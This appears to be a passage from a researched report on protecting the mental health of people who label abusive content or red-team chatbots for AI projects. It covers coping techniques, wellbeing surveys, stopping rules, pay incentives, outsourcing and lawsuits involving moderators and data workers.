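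The title is slightly too strong, because people who imagined the glass rated their intrusions as significantly less vivid, unwanted and intrusive. They also reported less distress, but that difference could be due to chance.

Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because only people who had intrusions gave ratings. The published figures imply that 80 people in the glass group did so, compared with 68 of the 102 in the other group. If the exercise caused faint intrusions in some people who would otherwise have had none, average vividness would fall without anyone being better off.

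Forty people in the glass group thought the exercise had helped, but their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the other 60. McDonough and colleagues suggest that people who are more sensitive to disturbing images may be more motivated to believe in the technique. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weak evidence, but it is another reason not to judge a protection by whether people say it works.

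The glass was supposed to make the images feel further away, but it didn't. Participants already felt distant from the images, perhaps because they saw them on a screen. Other ways of creating distance might work better. McDonough and colleagues cite a review of 100 studies in which psychological distance reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation, but those studies covered tasks such as recalling a personal memory or imagining a scene. These methods would need to be tested on people who label hundreds of items.

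### Tetris and other games

Another technique is playing the video game Tetris, either soon after an event that might cause intrusive memories or once they have started. These memories are often visual. Tetris is also visual, since players turn falling blocks to fit them together. In theory, the game competes with the memory for the same mental resources and weakens its visual details.

In *Preventing intrusive memories after trauma via a brief intervention*, Iyadurai, Blackwell and colleagues (2017) took this method from the laboratory to a hospital emergency department. Patients received a reminder of the trauma and then played Tetris for about 20 minutes. The reminder is essential, and *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* stresses that playing Tetris alone is not expected to reduce intrusions.

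According to the same review, laboratory studies have found fewer intrusions with the full procedure than with no task or with other activities. Results are mixed on whether the game has to be visual. In *Tetris and Word games lead to fewer intrusive memories* (Hagenaars, Holmes and colleagues, 2017), people watched a distressing film and were reminded of it four days later. Both Tetris and word games then led to fewer intrusions than the reminder alone. But according to the review, verbal tasks usually don't help and have sometimes increased intrusions.

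Techniques that reduce the number of intrusive memories may not make the remaining ones less intense or distressing. Badawi, Steel and Berle (2022), in *Visuospatial Working Memory Tasks May Not Reduce the Intensity or Distress*, randomly assigned 110 people to Tetris, another visual task or a control condition after a distressing film. Over the following week, neither task reduced the intensity or distress of intrusive memories more than the control condition did.

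There does not seem to be a trial of this method among content moderators or crowd annotators. TaskUs included visual games in its programme alongside many other activities, so its study can't isolate their effect. The procedure also fits labelling poorly. A crash victim has one event to recall, while an annotator may have seen 40 abusive posts that day, many of them without pictures. Asking an annotator to recall the worst one at home, with no clinician available, could do harm. Requesters should not build the procedure into a labelling task without a trial.

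### What a requester can offer people it never meets

Like crowd annotators, many red-teamers work remotely on short contracts, without an employer's health benefits. Pendse and colleagues looked at how actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators protect themselves, and adapted their methods for red-teamers. The researchers did not test these adaptations, and some suit annotators badly. For example, actors' exercises for separating themselves from a character are of little use to annotators, who haven't been playing one.

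Paid recovery time is the easiest measure to transfer. In the invented project from earlier sections, annotators complete 243 daily sessions of 33 minutes. Five extra paid minutes after each session would total about 20 hours and cost $304, or 15% of the labelling wages. Annotators could spend the time however they liked. The requester should pay for it automatically, because a claim form would put people off.

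A requester can also set up an online group where annotators talk under pseudonyms. Pendse and colleagues suggest keeping such groups separate from the company. An annotator who fears losing work will not complain freely in a chat that the requester reads. A paid former annotator could run the group and enforce the rule against describing posts. Joining should be optional. Some of the African moderators resented having to attend team activities, and one said the employer deducted the cost from the pay of those who stayed away.

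Counselling is more expensive. If five of the 27 annotators each had two sessions at $100 per session, the bill would be $1,000, about half of the labelling wages. The requester could contract an outside provider that reports only the number of sessions, so that nobody involved in the project learns who used them. The requester should tell annotators this before they decide whether to book. Pendse and colleagues suggest journaling or other exercises for people who don't want to talk about what they saw.

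A requester that can't afford counselling can at least list free services, but annotators must be able to use them where they live. One former Facebook moderator had returned to South Africa with only a Kenyan helpline number and could not afford the call. Abdelkadir and colleagues gave their participants contacts in Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco. A requester that recruits in several countries should list contacts in each one and check that the numbers work.

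Pendse and colleagues also recommend telling workers what their work has achieved. A requester could write to annotators when a classifier trained on their labels goes into use, and explain honestly what it does. This takes almost no effort. They also suggest reminding red-teamers of the positive things people create with AI, but this needs more caution, given how experienced moderators reacted to pleasant images.

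Support should continue after the last batch, since some people may notice a problem only after they stop. A crowd platform may close the message thread when a project ends, so the requester should give annotators the counselling details in a form they can keep and tell them how long any paid sessions will be available.

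## Monitoring annotators during the project

Offers of support help only the annotators who accept them, and a requester on a crowd platform can't see who is struggling. Someone has to ask annotators how they are coping, and keep asking after the first day. Few projects that label abusive content have published their annotators' answers, and the published figures are easy to misread.

### Ways to find out

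A pilot can reveal serious problems before many people see the material, but it can easily miss harm that affects only a minority of annotators. If a task badly upsets one annotator in 20, a pilot with 20 people has a 36% chance of including no one who reacts that way. With 100 people, the chance is below 1%.

Small teams often rely on meetings. Swain and colleagues held a 15-minute wellbeing session every day, using activities suggested by the World Health Organization. Saha and colleagues met their annotators regularly to check on their mental health. *HateMM* (2023) reports similar meetings with its four student annotators, who watched hateful videos.

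Meetings reveal distress only if annotators will admit to it in front of the people who assign their work. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock et al., 2024) describes weekly meetings at which a researcher went over the annotators' results from the previous week and discussed difficult comments. One group got a raise from $15 to $18 an hour for its speed and agreement, so annotators who were upset by the comments had a reason not to say so at the meetings. The team also held exit interviews, which can improve the next project but come too late to pause the current one.

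Kirk and colleagues recommend offering both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback, since people differ in what they will say openly. They acknowledge that staying in touch may be harder with crowd workers.

Annotators' behaviour can also be a warning sign. Some of the task designers interviewed by Qian and colleagues watched completion rates and looked for unusual answers. After failing to warn workers properly, one designer received more short, vague answers and thought the workers might be paying less attention. But short answers may also come from people who are bored or in a hurry.

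Speed is an even weaker sign. In the survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 41.5% of workers said that when a task has a minimum time, they spend the extra time on other things. Comparing each annotator's pace on abusive posts with their own pace on harmless ones is more informative, as is looking for a sudden rise in skipping. Even then, the requester should treat a change as a reason to ask the annotator, not as proof of harm.

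In the same survey, 18.4% of workers said they answered questions about mental health untruthfully, and 19.1% said such questions made them abandon a task. One worker lied because requesters had been known to send the police for a welfare check. A question about the task, such as how upsetting today's posts were, is less intrusive than a clinical questionnaire. The requester should also tell annotators who will read their answers and what that person will do if an answer raises concern.

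### Two DeepMind surveys

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published unusually detailed results from two projects. In the first, described in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), contractors judged whether text written by language models was toxic. They were paid by the hour, could split their time between this task and harmless ones, and could opt out. At most 30% of the samples scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity classifier.

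The wellbeing survey appeared after an annotator's first 100 annotations, or at the start of work for someone returning to the task, and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes. It asked whether the task harmed their wellbeing more than similar tasks without negative language. Welbl and colleagues took the most negative answer each person ever gave:

| Worst answer | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
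| Much more | 30.2% |
| A bit more | 32.1% |
| The same | 26.4% |
| Less | 11.3% |

These percentages fit a group of 53 people (16, 17, 14 and 6), although the paper elsewhere gives a pool of 49.

The second project, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), built Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules such as not making threats. It recruited British graduates as raters through a crowdsourcing platform, so its results are direct evidence about crowd annotators. In one task, raters tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking a rule, and in the other they read a finished conversation and judged whether Sparrow had broken one.

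After each task involving a rule about harmful language, raters answered much the same question as in the earlier project, with an extra option for those who thought they had seen no harmful language. In 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) for the provocation task, raters reported a more negative effect than from similar tasks without such language. In the reading task, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) reported this.

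The figures for Sparrow's raters and for the earlier annotators, 62.3% of whom reported a more negative effect, count different things, so they can't show that Sparrow's raters were ten or more times less likely to be harmed. Counting each person's worst answer produces a higher figure the more often people are surveyed. If every annotator had a 10% chance of giving a negative answer on any survey, 10% would have given at least one after one survey, 41% after five, and 65% after ten. The share of all survey answers that were negative would still be 10%.

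The 2.3% figure can understate the share of people who reported harm, because someone who fills in many surveys and reports harm once adds far more harmless answers than harmful ones. Glaese and colleagues don't say how many people completed the 533 surveys. If 60 people did and each negative answer came from a different person, 20% of them reported harm at some point.

Many of Sparrow's raters may also have seen nothing harmful. In two pilots of the provocation task, with 120 raters in total, seven said the task affected them less than similar tasks and seven said about the same. The other 106 thought they had not been exposed to harmful language, so the pilots were weak evidence that exposure was safe. If the same share of the 533 later surveys came from people who saw nothing harmful, only about 62 surveys would be from people who did, and the 12 negative answers would be 19% of those.

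The 6.2% for the reading task is at least a percentage of people, but it too may include raters who saw nothing harmful. The two projects also used different tasks and recruited different annotators. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the results directly, but were still surprised by the gap. They suggest that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting raters skip tasks may have helped, but say they have not tested this.

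This guess is reasonable, but the earlier contractors could also switch to harmless work and opt out, and most of their samples had low toxicity scores. To test it, a requester could randomly assign some annotators to mixed batches and others to batches of abusive posts only, offer a skip button to half of each group, and ask everyone the same question equally often.

The question is also hard to answer. Annotators who have never done a similar task without toxic language have to imagine one, and "more" could mean slightly worse than a pleasant task or much worse than a bad one. Six of the earlier annotators apparently said that toxic text affected them less than harmless text, perhaps because they found it more interesting or misread the question.

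Some of the most useful information came from Sparrow's free-text box, and a multiple-choice question would have missed it. Several raters felt bad about what they had written to provoke the chatbot and wanted the researchers to know they didn't believe it. The researchers changed the instructions to say that they understood this. Another rater pointed out that just being asked to consider a topic could be upsetting, even with the option to skip it. In the reading task, raters saw the whole conversation before deciding whether to skip it, so skipping could not prevent the exposure.

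### Later projects

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a survey of freelancers who reviewed conversations in which other people had tried to make a chatbot behave badly. The researchers meant to send the survey after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations. But they sent it by hand through a shared Slack channel instead of building it into the task, and answers came in only sporadically. Fifteen people submitted 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 to 4.

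The average for "upset" was 0.31, and the researchers concluded that participants generally enjoyed the work. But over 49 responses, that average is a total of about 15 points, which could come from fifteen responses of 1 or from three of 4 and three of 1. Those two patterns would call for very different reactions. The survey was anonymous, which may have encouraged honesty but made it harder to help anyone who gave a 4. It covered only the reviewers, not the much larger group who wrote the attacks.

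*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) assessed participants before and after the work, which neither DeepMind nor Anthropic did. Twenty students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like them. Their distress, rated from 0 to 100, rose by an average of 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. They also came to think that others valued their group less. Their self-esteem did not change significantly, so measuring it alone would have missed the harm.

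Five of the 20 people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt hurt, tense or ashamed. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time for the task. Wanting to continue is therefore poor evidence that people are unharmed.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from the difficulty of the task rather than the stereotypes. The study may also understate the risk to an unscreened crowd, because the researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep. Staff trained in counselling watched each session by video and could end it, and participants received full pay even if they stopped early. That is good protection for 20 people, but few crowd projects could afford it for every session.

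### When the worst affected leave

Like the surveys of current moderators, both DeepMind surveys could miss people who had already left. Welbl and colleagues, for example, would not have heard from someone who quit after 80 annotations. If the annotators harmed by a task leave, survey results can improve even though the task is no less harmful.

Suppose a project's 27 annotators rate their distress from 0 to 10. Before they start, 18 give a rating of 2 and nine give a rating of 5. By day four, the first group's ratings have risen to 3 and the second group's to 9. The nine then quit. By day seven, the remaining 18 annotators' ratings have risen to 4.

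| | People answering | Average distress |
|---|---|---|
| Before work | 27 | 3.0 |
| Day four | 27 | 5.0 |
| Day seven | 18 | 4.0 |

The average falls from 5 to 4 between days four and seven, although everyone still working feels worse. If the requester includes the last answers of the nine who left, the day-seven average is 5.7. That figure may be too high, because some of them may have recovered after they quit.

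It is better to ask annotators why they stopped. The requester can send everyone who leaves a single paid question, with tiredness, pay, lack of time and the content among the possible answers. The requester should ask only once, since repeated messages could make people feel they were in trouble. If some never reply, the requester should report a range for the number harmed. For example, if two of the 18 remaining annotators report harm and nothing is known about the other nine, the range is two to 11 of the 27, or 7% to 41%.

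### A rule for pausing

The Sparrow project's strict budgets come closest to a published stopping rule. Glaese and colleagues limited how many examples they collected for each type of harm and how often annotators could see certain types. They raised the limits only when annotators did not report an effect on their wellbeing. This is a sensible start, but they don't say how many negative reports would have kept a limit in place. Unless that number is chosen in advance, a requester with a deadline can dismiss the latest complaints as exceptions.

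A usable rule starts with asking annotators how distressed they feel before they begin work. They should answer before they see the content warning, because warnings make people more anxious, and a first answer inflated by the warning would make any later rise in distress look smaller.

The requester can then repeat the question at the start of each day, because an annotator who still feels worse the next morning is a greater concern than one whose mood falls only during a session. Answers at the end of a session matter too, but mood fell in every group in the experiment by Park and colleagues, so a rule to stop work after any fall during a session would halt almost every hate speech project.

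For the invented project, a rule could have two levels:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One person starts a day at least 3 points above their first answer | Offer that person harmless posts at the same pay, and counselling details |
| Five people do so on the same day | Pause abusive posts for everyone and find out why |

People who say they quit because of the content should count towards the five. Each person counts once, however many surveys they complete.

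Neither number has been tested, but we can estimate the false alarms. Suppose illness, family trouble and other problems unrelated to the posts give each annotator a 5% chance of crossing the 3-point line on any day. If all 27 work every day, a threshold of three people would pause the project at least once in nine days about 77% of the time, even if the posts did no harm. With a threshold of five, that falls to about 9%. If the posts pushed a fifth of annotators over the line each day, the project would reach the threshold of five on about two days in three.

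A lower threshold may still be right for graphic violence, since a day's delay does less harm than continued exposure. A single alarming comment in the free-text box should also trigger a review. The requester must decide how to respond if an annotator mentions suicide, and explain this to annotators before they answer.

Monitoring fails if annotators lose income for answering honestly. In the survey of MTurk workers, 17.1% said they would answer untruthfully if they feared their answers would be used against them. Moderators who worried about confidentiality also tended to have worse mental health. Someone who doesn't approve work or choose annotators for future projects should read the answers. Storing the answers under random codes lets that person compare each annotator's answers over time and contact anyone who needs help without identifying them to the requester.

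Pausing must not cost annotators money. If the project stopped five people after their fourth day and had no harmless work for them, each would lose about $42 over the five remaining days. Paying all five in full would cost $208, about a tenth of the labelling budget. The survey takes 30 seconds in each of the 243 daily sessions, which adds about two hours of paid time, or $30.

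## Pay, contracts and legal responsibility

Annotators can follow a welfare rule only if they can afford to, and pay that rises with speed gives them a reason to skip breaks. When several companies separate the annotator from the client, each can say that another was responsible for providing counselling. Courts have begun to hear complaints about both problems, mostly from moderators who are employees.

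### How pay and quotas defeat welfare rules

In the invented project from earlier sections, $15 an hour at 20 seconds a post works out at 8.3 cents a post. If the requester pays that rate per post, an annotator who takes 10 seconds a post earns $30 an hour, and one who takes 40 seconds earns $7.50. A ten-minute break costs the average annotator $2.50. The best-paid annotators are therefore those who read the most abusive posts per hour and rest the least.

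Employers of moderators create the same incentive with bonuses. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers in six countries. Some workers depended on productivity bonuses for as much as half their pay. Interviewees often left blurring tools off to protect their performance scores. One moderator in Tunisia described playing videos at double or triple speed to meet targets that had more than doubled in a year. At triple speed, someone with a one-hour exposure limit can watch three hours of footage.

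Two of the moderators could switch off the most disturbing content, but they then received few or no tasks, were counted as inactive and earned nothing for that time. UNI, a federation of unions, campaigns on these issues, so its interviews are better evidence of how such schemes fail than of how common they are.

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written with the advocacy group TechEquity, describes similar pressures in the United States. It covers 160 data workers of all kinds, not only those who label abuse. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for that time. For someone with median pay and hours, three unpaid hours a week lower effective pay to $13.59 an hour, and eight lower it to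 $11.76.

Waiting without pay makes it harder to turn down an abusive task when one appears, or to stop while more are available. Many of the workers also had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, so most could not get counselling that way.

### Toxic text for OpenAI

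*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on internal documents and payslips from a text-labelling project in Kenya, and on interviews with four of its workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company, where about three dozen employees labelled them to train a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. The employees worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so those on the sexual abuse team had no milder subject to switch to.

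The workers and the two companies disagree about the conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | Understood that Sama offered one-to-one sessions |

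The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 400 words and people read 250 words a minute, 70 passages would take just under two hours to read, 150 would take four and 250 would take almost seven. The dispute is about whether these employees spent a small part of the day on this material or most of it. Workers earned commission for speed and accuracy, so 70 could have been the formal requirement, and people could have read more to earn more. But three workers told Perrigo that the company expected 150 to 250.

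Both accounts of the counselling could be true. A therapist may be available all day even if workers have no time for an appointment, and the workers said they rarely went because of the pressure to be productive. A requester who wants to know whether counselling works should ask how many people used it during paid hours.

The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Extra pay for unpleasant work is fair, but workers who moved to harmless work would lose 29% of that income. Sama ended the project eight months early, after a separate dispute over sexual and violent images it had begun collecting for OpenAI. Sama said OpenAI's instructions had come to include illegal categories, and OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse. Most of the text workers moved to jobs without the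 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". If Sama had kept paying the bonus for a few months after people moved, they would have been protected from the material without a sudden pay cut.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the fee also covered benefits, infrastructure, quality checks and team leaders. Paying the workers an extra dollar an hour would have added 8% to OpenAI's bill, before any tax on that dollar. A client that wants annotators to earn a certain wage has to put that wage in the contract, because a generous fee may not reach them.

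### Outsourcing and secrecy

OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama managed pay and mental health care, and that it had understood Sama would limit workers' exposure to explicit content and let them opt out without penalty. OpenAI gave no figure for that limit. If it had asked for the number of hours and checked it with the workers, it could have discovered the dispute over workload while the project was still running.

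According to UNI, outsourcing firms hold the employment contracts, but the technology companies largely decide the tools, review policies and performance measures. A contractor that adds an hour of breaks must meet the same target in less time or persuade the client to lower it. Requesters who hire annotators through a data company should therefore specify the daily limit, rule out speed targets for abusive items, and keep the right to speak to annotators without their managers present.

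Workers who get counselling through their employer can lose it along with their job when a client ends a contract. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

On crowd platforms, the requester chooses the content and the pay, and the platform sets the rules, but usually neither accepts the duties of an employer. Annotators can therefore lack an employer's protections even when there are few intermediaries, just as they can in a long chain of contractors.

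Secrecy clauses make these problems harder to discover. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes an exit form, filed in a Kenyan court, that barred former Sama workers for five years from disclosing anything about the company or their work. Clients have good reasons to keep users' posts private, but a worker who signs such a form may not know whether it allows them to tell a doctor why they can't sleep.

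UNI accepts secrecy about clients' information but not about safety, mental health or working conditions. A requester can follow this at no cost by adding two sentences to the agreement, one letting annotators discuss their pay, conditions and health with anyone, and another letting them describe the material itself to a doctor or therapist.

### What better terms would cost

The invented project pays $2,025 in labelling wages to 27 people over nine days. These are the extra costs of four improvements:

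| Change | Extra cost | Share of labelling wages |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, if people slow from 20 to 25 seconds a post | $506 | 25% |
| Five-minute paid break each day | $304 | 15% |
| At least one hour's pay each day | $1,620 | 80% |
| Monthly counselling for one person for two years | $2,400 | 119% |

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the requester has to measure the time. Software that tracks people's screens is intrusive, and automatic timers record a break and a slow internet connection the same way. A simpler option is a fixed payment for each batch, based on the pace of slower annotators in a pilot. This still rewards speed, but nobody has to rush to earn a decent wage.

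The guaranteed hour is expensive because the daily limit leaves each person only 33 minutes of work, so the requester would pay for 27 idle minutes. If the requester has harmless posts for people to label in that time, the guarantee is much better value, and annotators have less reason to look for another abusive task the same day.

Long-term counselling for even one annotator would cost more than all the labelling. Few requesters will pay that for a nine-day project, and those who want to may have no way to reach the annotator a year later. The platform is better placed to provide counselling. If it added 5% to the cost of tasks with abusive content, 24 projects of this size would fund the two years of counselling in the table. The fund would also help annotators who had worked for ten requesters and couldn't tell which project had made them ill.

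### Where the law stands

Most of the important cases concern people who worked for a contractor. Those against Scale AI, a data-labelling company, are the main exceptions.

| Case or rule | Latest step | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook settlement, United States | $52 million agreed in 2020 | Moderators hired through contractors |
| *Young v. ByteDance*, United States | Court let the claims proceed | TikTok moderators hired through contractors |
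| Barcelona ruling on illness | Decided in 2024 | One employed moderator |
| Cases against Meta and its contractors, Kenya | Court summoned witnesses in April 2026 | Former employees of contractors |
| *McKinney v. Scale AI*, United States | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval | Freelancers and agency workers living in California |
| *Schuster v. Scale AI*, United States | Complaint filed in January 2025 | Freelancers |
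| ILO convention on platform work | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Employed and self-employed platform workers |

Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* reports that the Facebook settlement went to American moderators with long-term mental health problems. The agreement also required weekly one-to-one sessions with a licensed counsellor for moderators who saw disturbing content daily, and tools to mute videos and show them in black and white. The counselling was probably more useful than the tools, since greyscale did little for people's mood in later experiments. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Facebook owed these moderators a duty of care.

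In California, a company that hires a contractor is usually not liable when the contractor's workers are injured. Goldman explains in *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators’ Lawsuit* that a court let *Young v. ByteDance* proceed past an early stage despite this rule. TikTok had allegedly promised moderators a queue system that let them opt out of child sexual abuse material, but provided a faulty one. The court treated this as a possible case of unsafe equipment, and also cited allegations of unreasonable productivity standards. By the same reasoning, a requester might be liable for a skip button that doesn't work. But Goldman notes that similar suits by moderators have failed, and isn't sure why this one was allowed to proceed.

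In a sick-pay case in January 2024, a labour court in Barcelona ruled that the mental illness of a man who had moderated Meta's platforms for a contractor was a work accident, not an ordinary illness. That classification brings more generous benefits. The ruling does little to help annotators abroad who have no Spanish social insurance.

### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. A larger group of moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company and that it had not employed the moderators. The Kenyan courts rejected the first argument, and Meta lost its appeal in 2024. The larger group claimed $1.6 billion in compensation, according to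 ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

The second argument matters more for anyone who uses outsourced labour, and it is still undecided. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director and several people who had given evidence for Sama to face cross-examination. The director had sworn that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, which the moderators dispute. The combined case, now with 187 moderators in the larger group, was still waiting for a hearing date almost four years after Motaung sued. The companies deny the claims. According to Muthoni, they say professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

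Thirty more workers sued Meta and Sama in 2026 for 100 million shillings each, although the reported total of 3.6 billion would correspond to 36 people. Their work included labelling video from Meta's smart glasses to train AI, which makes this case closer to annotation than the earlier ones. One worker said he had received only sexual content from his first day, although this was not in his job description.

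The group filed work schedules with the court. One shows a seven-hour shift with a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for wellbeing. By January 2026 the shift was eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break. If the schedules are accurate, the break fell from 11% of the shift to 6%. Records like these are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. If the moderators win, Meta and similar clients will find it harder to leave welfare to a contractor. Such a ruling might still not help freelancers, because they have no employer, as the moderators did.

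### Suits by AI data workers

Scale AI recruits people through platforms such as Outlier to label data and write examples, and treats them as independent contractors. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in December 2024, arguing that these workers were employees. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) describes a complaint that workers had too little time to draft responses about self-harm and violence. *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker* reports that McKinney also alleged that workers were not paid for reading project guidelines. If this is true, they had a financial reason to skim the pages where a content warning would normally appear.

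King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* sets out the California test at the centre of the case. A worker counts as an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker:

- is free from its control,
- does work outside its usual business, and
- runs an independent business of the same kind.

Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, and meal and rest breaks. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, thinks Scale AI would have struggled to prove the first two conditions. That is plausible, since the company sells labelled data. But Scale AI settled without admitting liability, so the question remains open. A university that posts one labelling task could more easily argue that labelling is outside its usual business. It would still have to prove the other two conditions if a court decided that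 the university, rather than the platform, had hired the annotators.

Unlike the McKinney settlement, which is about wages, *Schuster v. Scale AI* is about psychological harm. Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* lists depression, anxiety and PTSD among the alleged injuries. *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that the workers also say Scale AI and two related firms failed to describe the disturbing content accurately. A win on such claims would help crowd annotators more than any of the moderators' cases, because the plaintiffs are independent contractors. It would also give requesters a legal reason to write specific warnings.

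Privacy law already protects freelancers in Europe. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the campaign group noyb filed five complaints there in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking of its workers. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November.

### The convention on platform work

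In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. The convention covers online work as well as jobs such as delivery, and applies whether or not the worker is an employee. It should therefore cover crowd annotators on most large platforms, although a country may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers.

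Countries that ratify the convention must take measures to prevent work-related illness among platform workers. They must also divide responsibility between platforms and any intermediaries, such as subcontractors. This could help close the gaps in responsibility that outsourcing leaves. The convention sets no exposure limit and mostly regulates platforms, not the requesters who use them. But each country decides what "other relevant actors" must do about safety, so a country could give requesters duties too.

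Several of the rights would be hard for an annotator to use. Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe is "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". This right suits sudden physical danger, such as a flood, better than gradual harm, such as sleep that gets worse over a month of reading racist posts. Workers can ask for a review when an automated system withholds money they are owed, but this rule may not cover a requester who rejects a batch by hand. Only employees are guaranteed the minimum wage, and countries need only consider extending it to others.

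The convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, Littler expects dozens of countries to ratify it, including EU members but not the United States. The convention could still affect American requesters, because it gives preference to the law of the country where the work is done.

### What unions and industry bodies ask for

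UNI's protocols would cap exposure to the most disturbing content at "one hour per day, five hours maximum per week" and ban quotas for that content. Moderators would also get at least one 45-minute individual counselling session a month, with therapists independent of the employer, and support for 24 months after the contract ends.

UNI says its one-hour limit mirrors best practice in emergency services, but none of the examples it gives from those professions is a limit on hours. They are measures such as debriefing, counselling and moving people out of the worst assignments after a set time. One hour is cautious, but it is no better tested than YouTube's four hours, and it would require four times as many people to review the same amount of material. The invented project's 33 minutes a day would be within UNI's limit.

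In June 2025 a global alliance of moderators' unions asked TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt mental health protocols throughout their supply chains, according to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025). Most of the protocols are designed for an employer who can offer permanent contracts and elected safety committees, but requesters can adopt the exposure limit and the ban on quotas without such an employer.

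The Data Labelers Association in Kenya organises people who label data for AI. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association wants better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. These demands don't include a specific limit on hours.

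The Partnership on AI, an industry coalition that OpenAI had joined by the time of Perrigo's article, has published guidelines for companies that buy data labelling. It advises them to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and give workers a way to raise problems. The advice is sensible and also works for freelancers, but it is voluntary, and none of the five points limits exposure to abusive content.

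Companies usually answer criticism by pointing to standards they already set. Facebook told Perrigo that it requires its contractors to "provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support". Teleperformance, a large outsourcing firm, went further and signed a global agreement with UNI in 2022 on the right to organise. Its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Teleperformance signs historic agreement allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023) reports that some of them had earned as little as $10 a day and said mental health support could take weeks to arrange.
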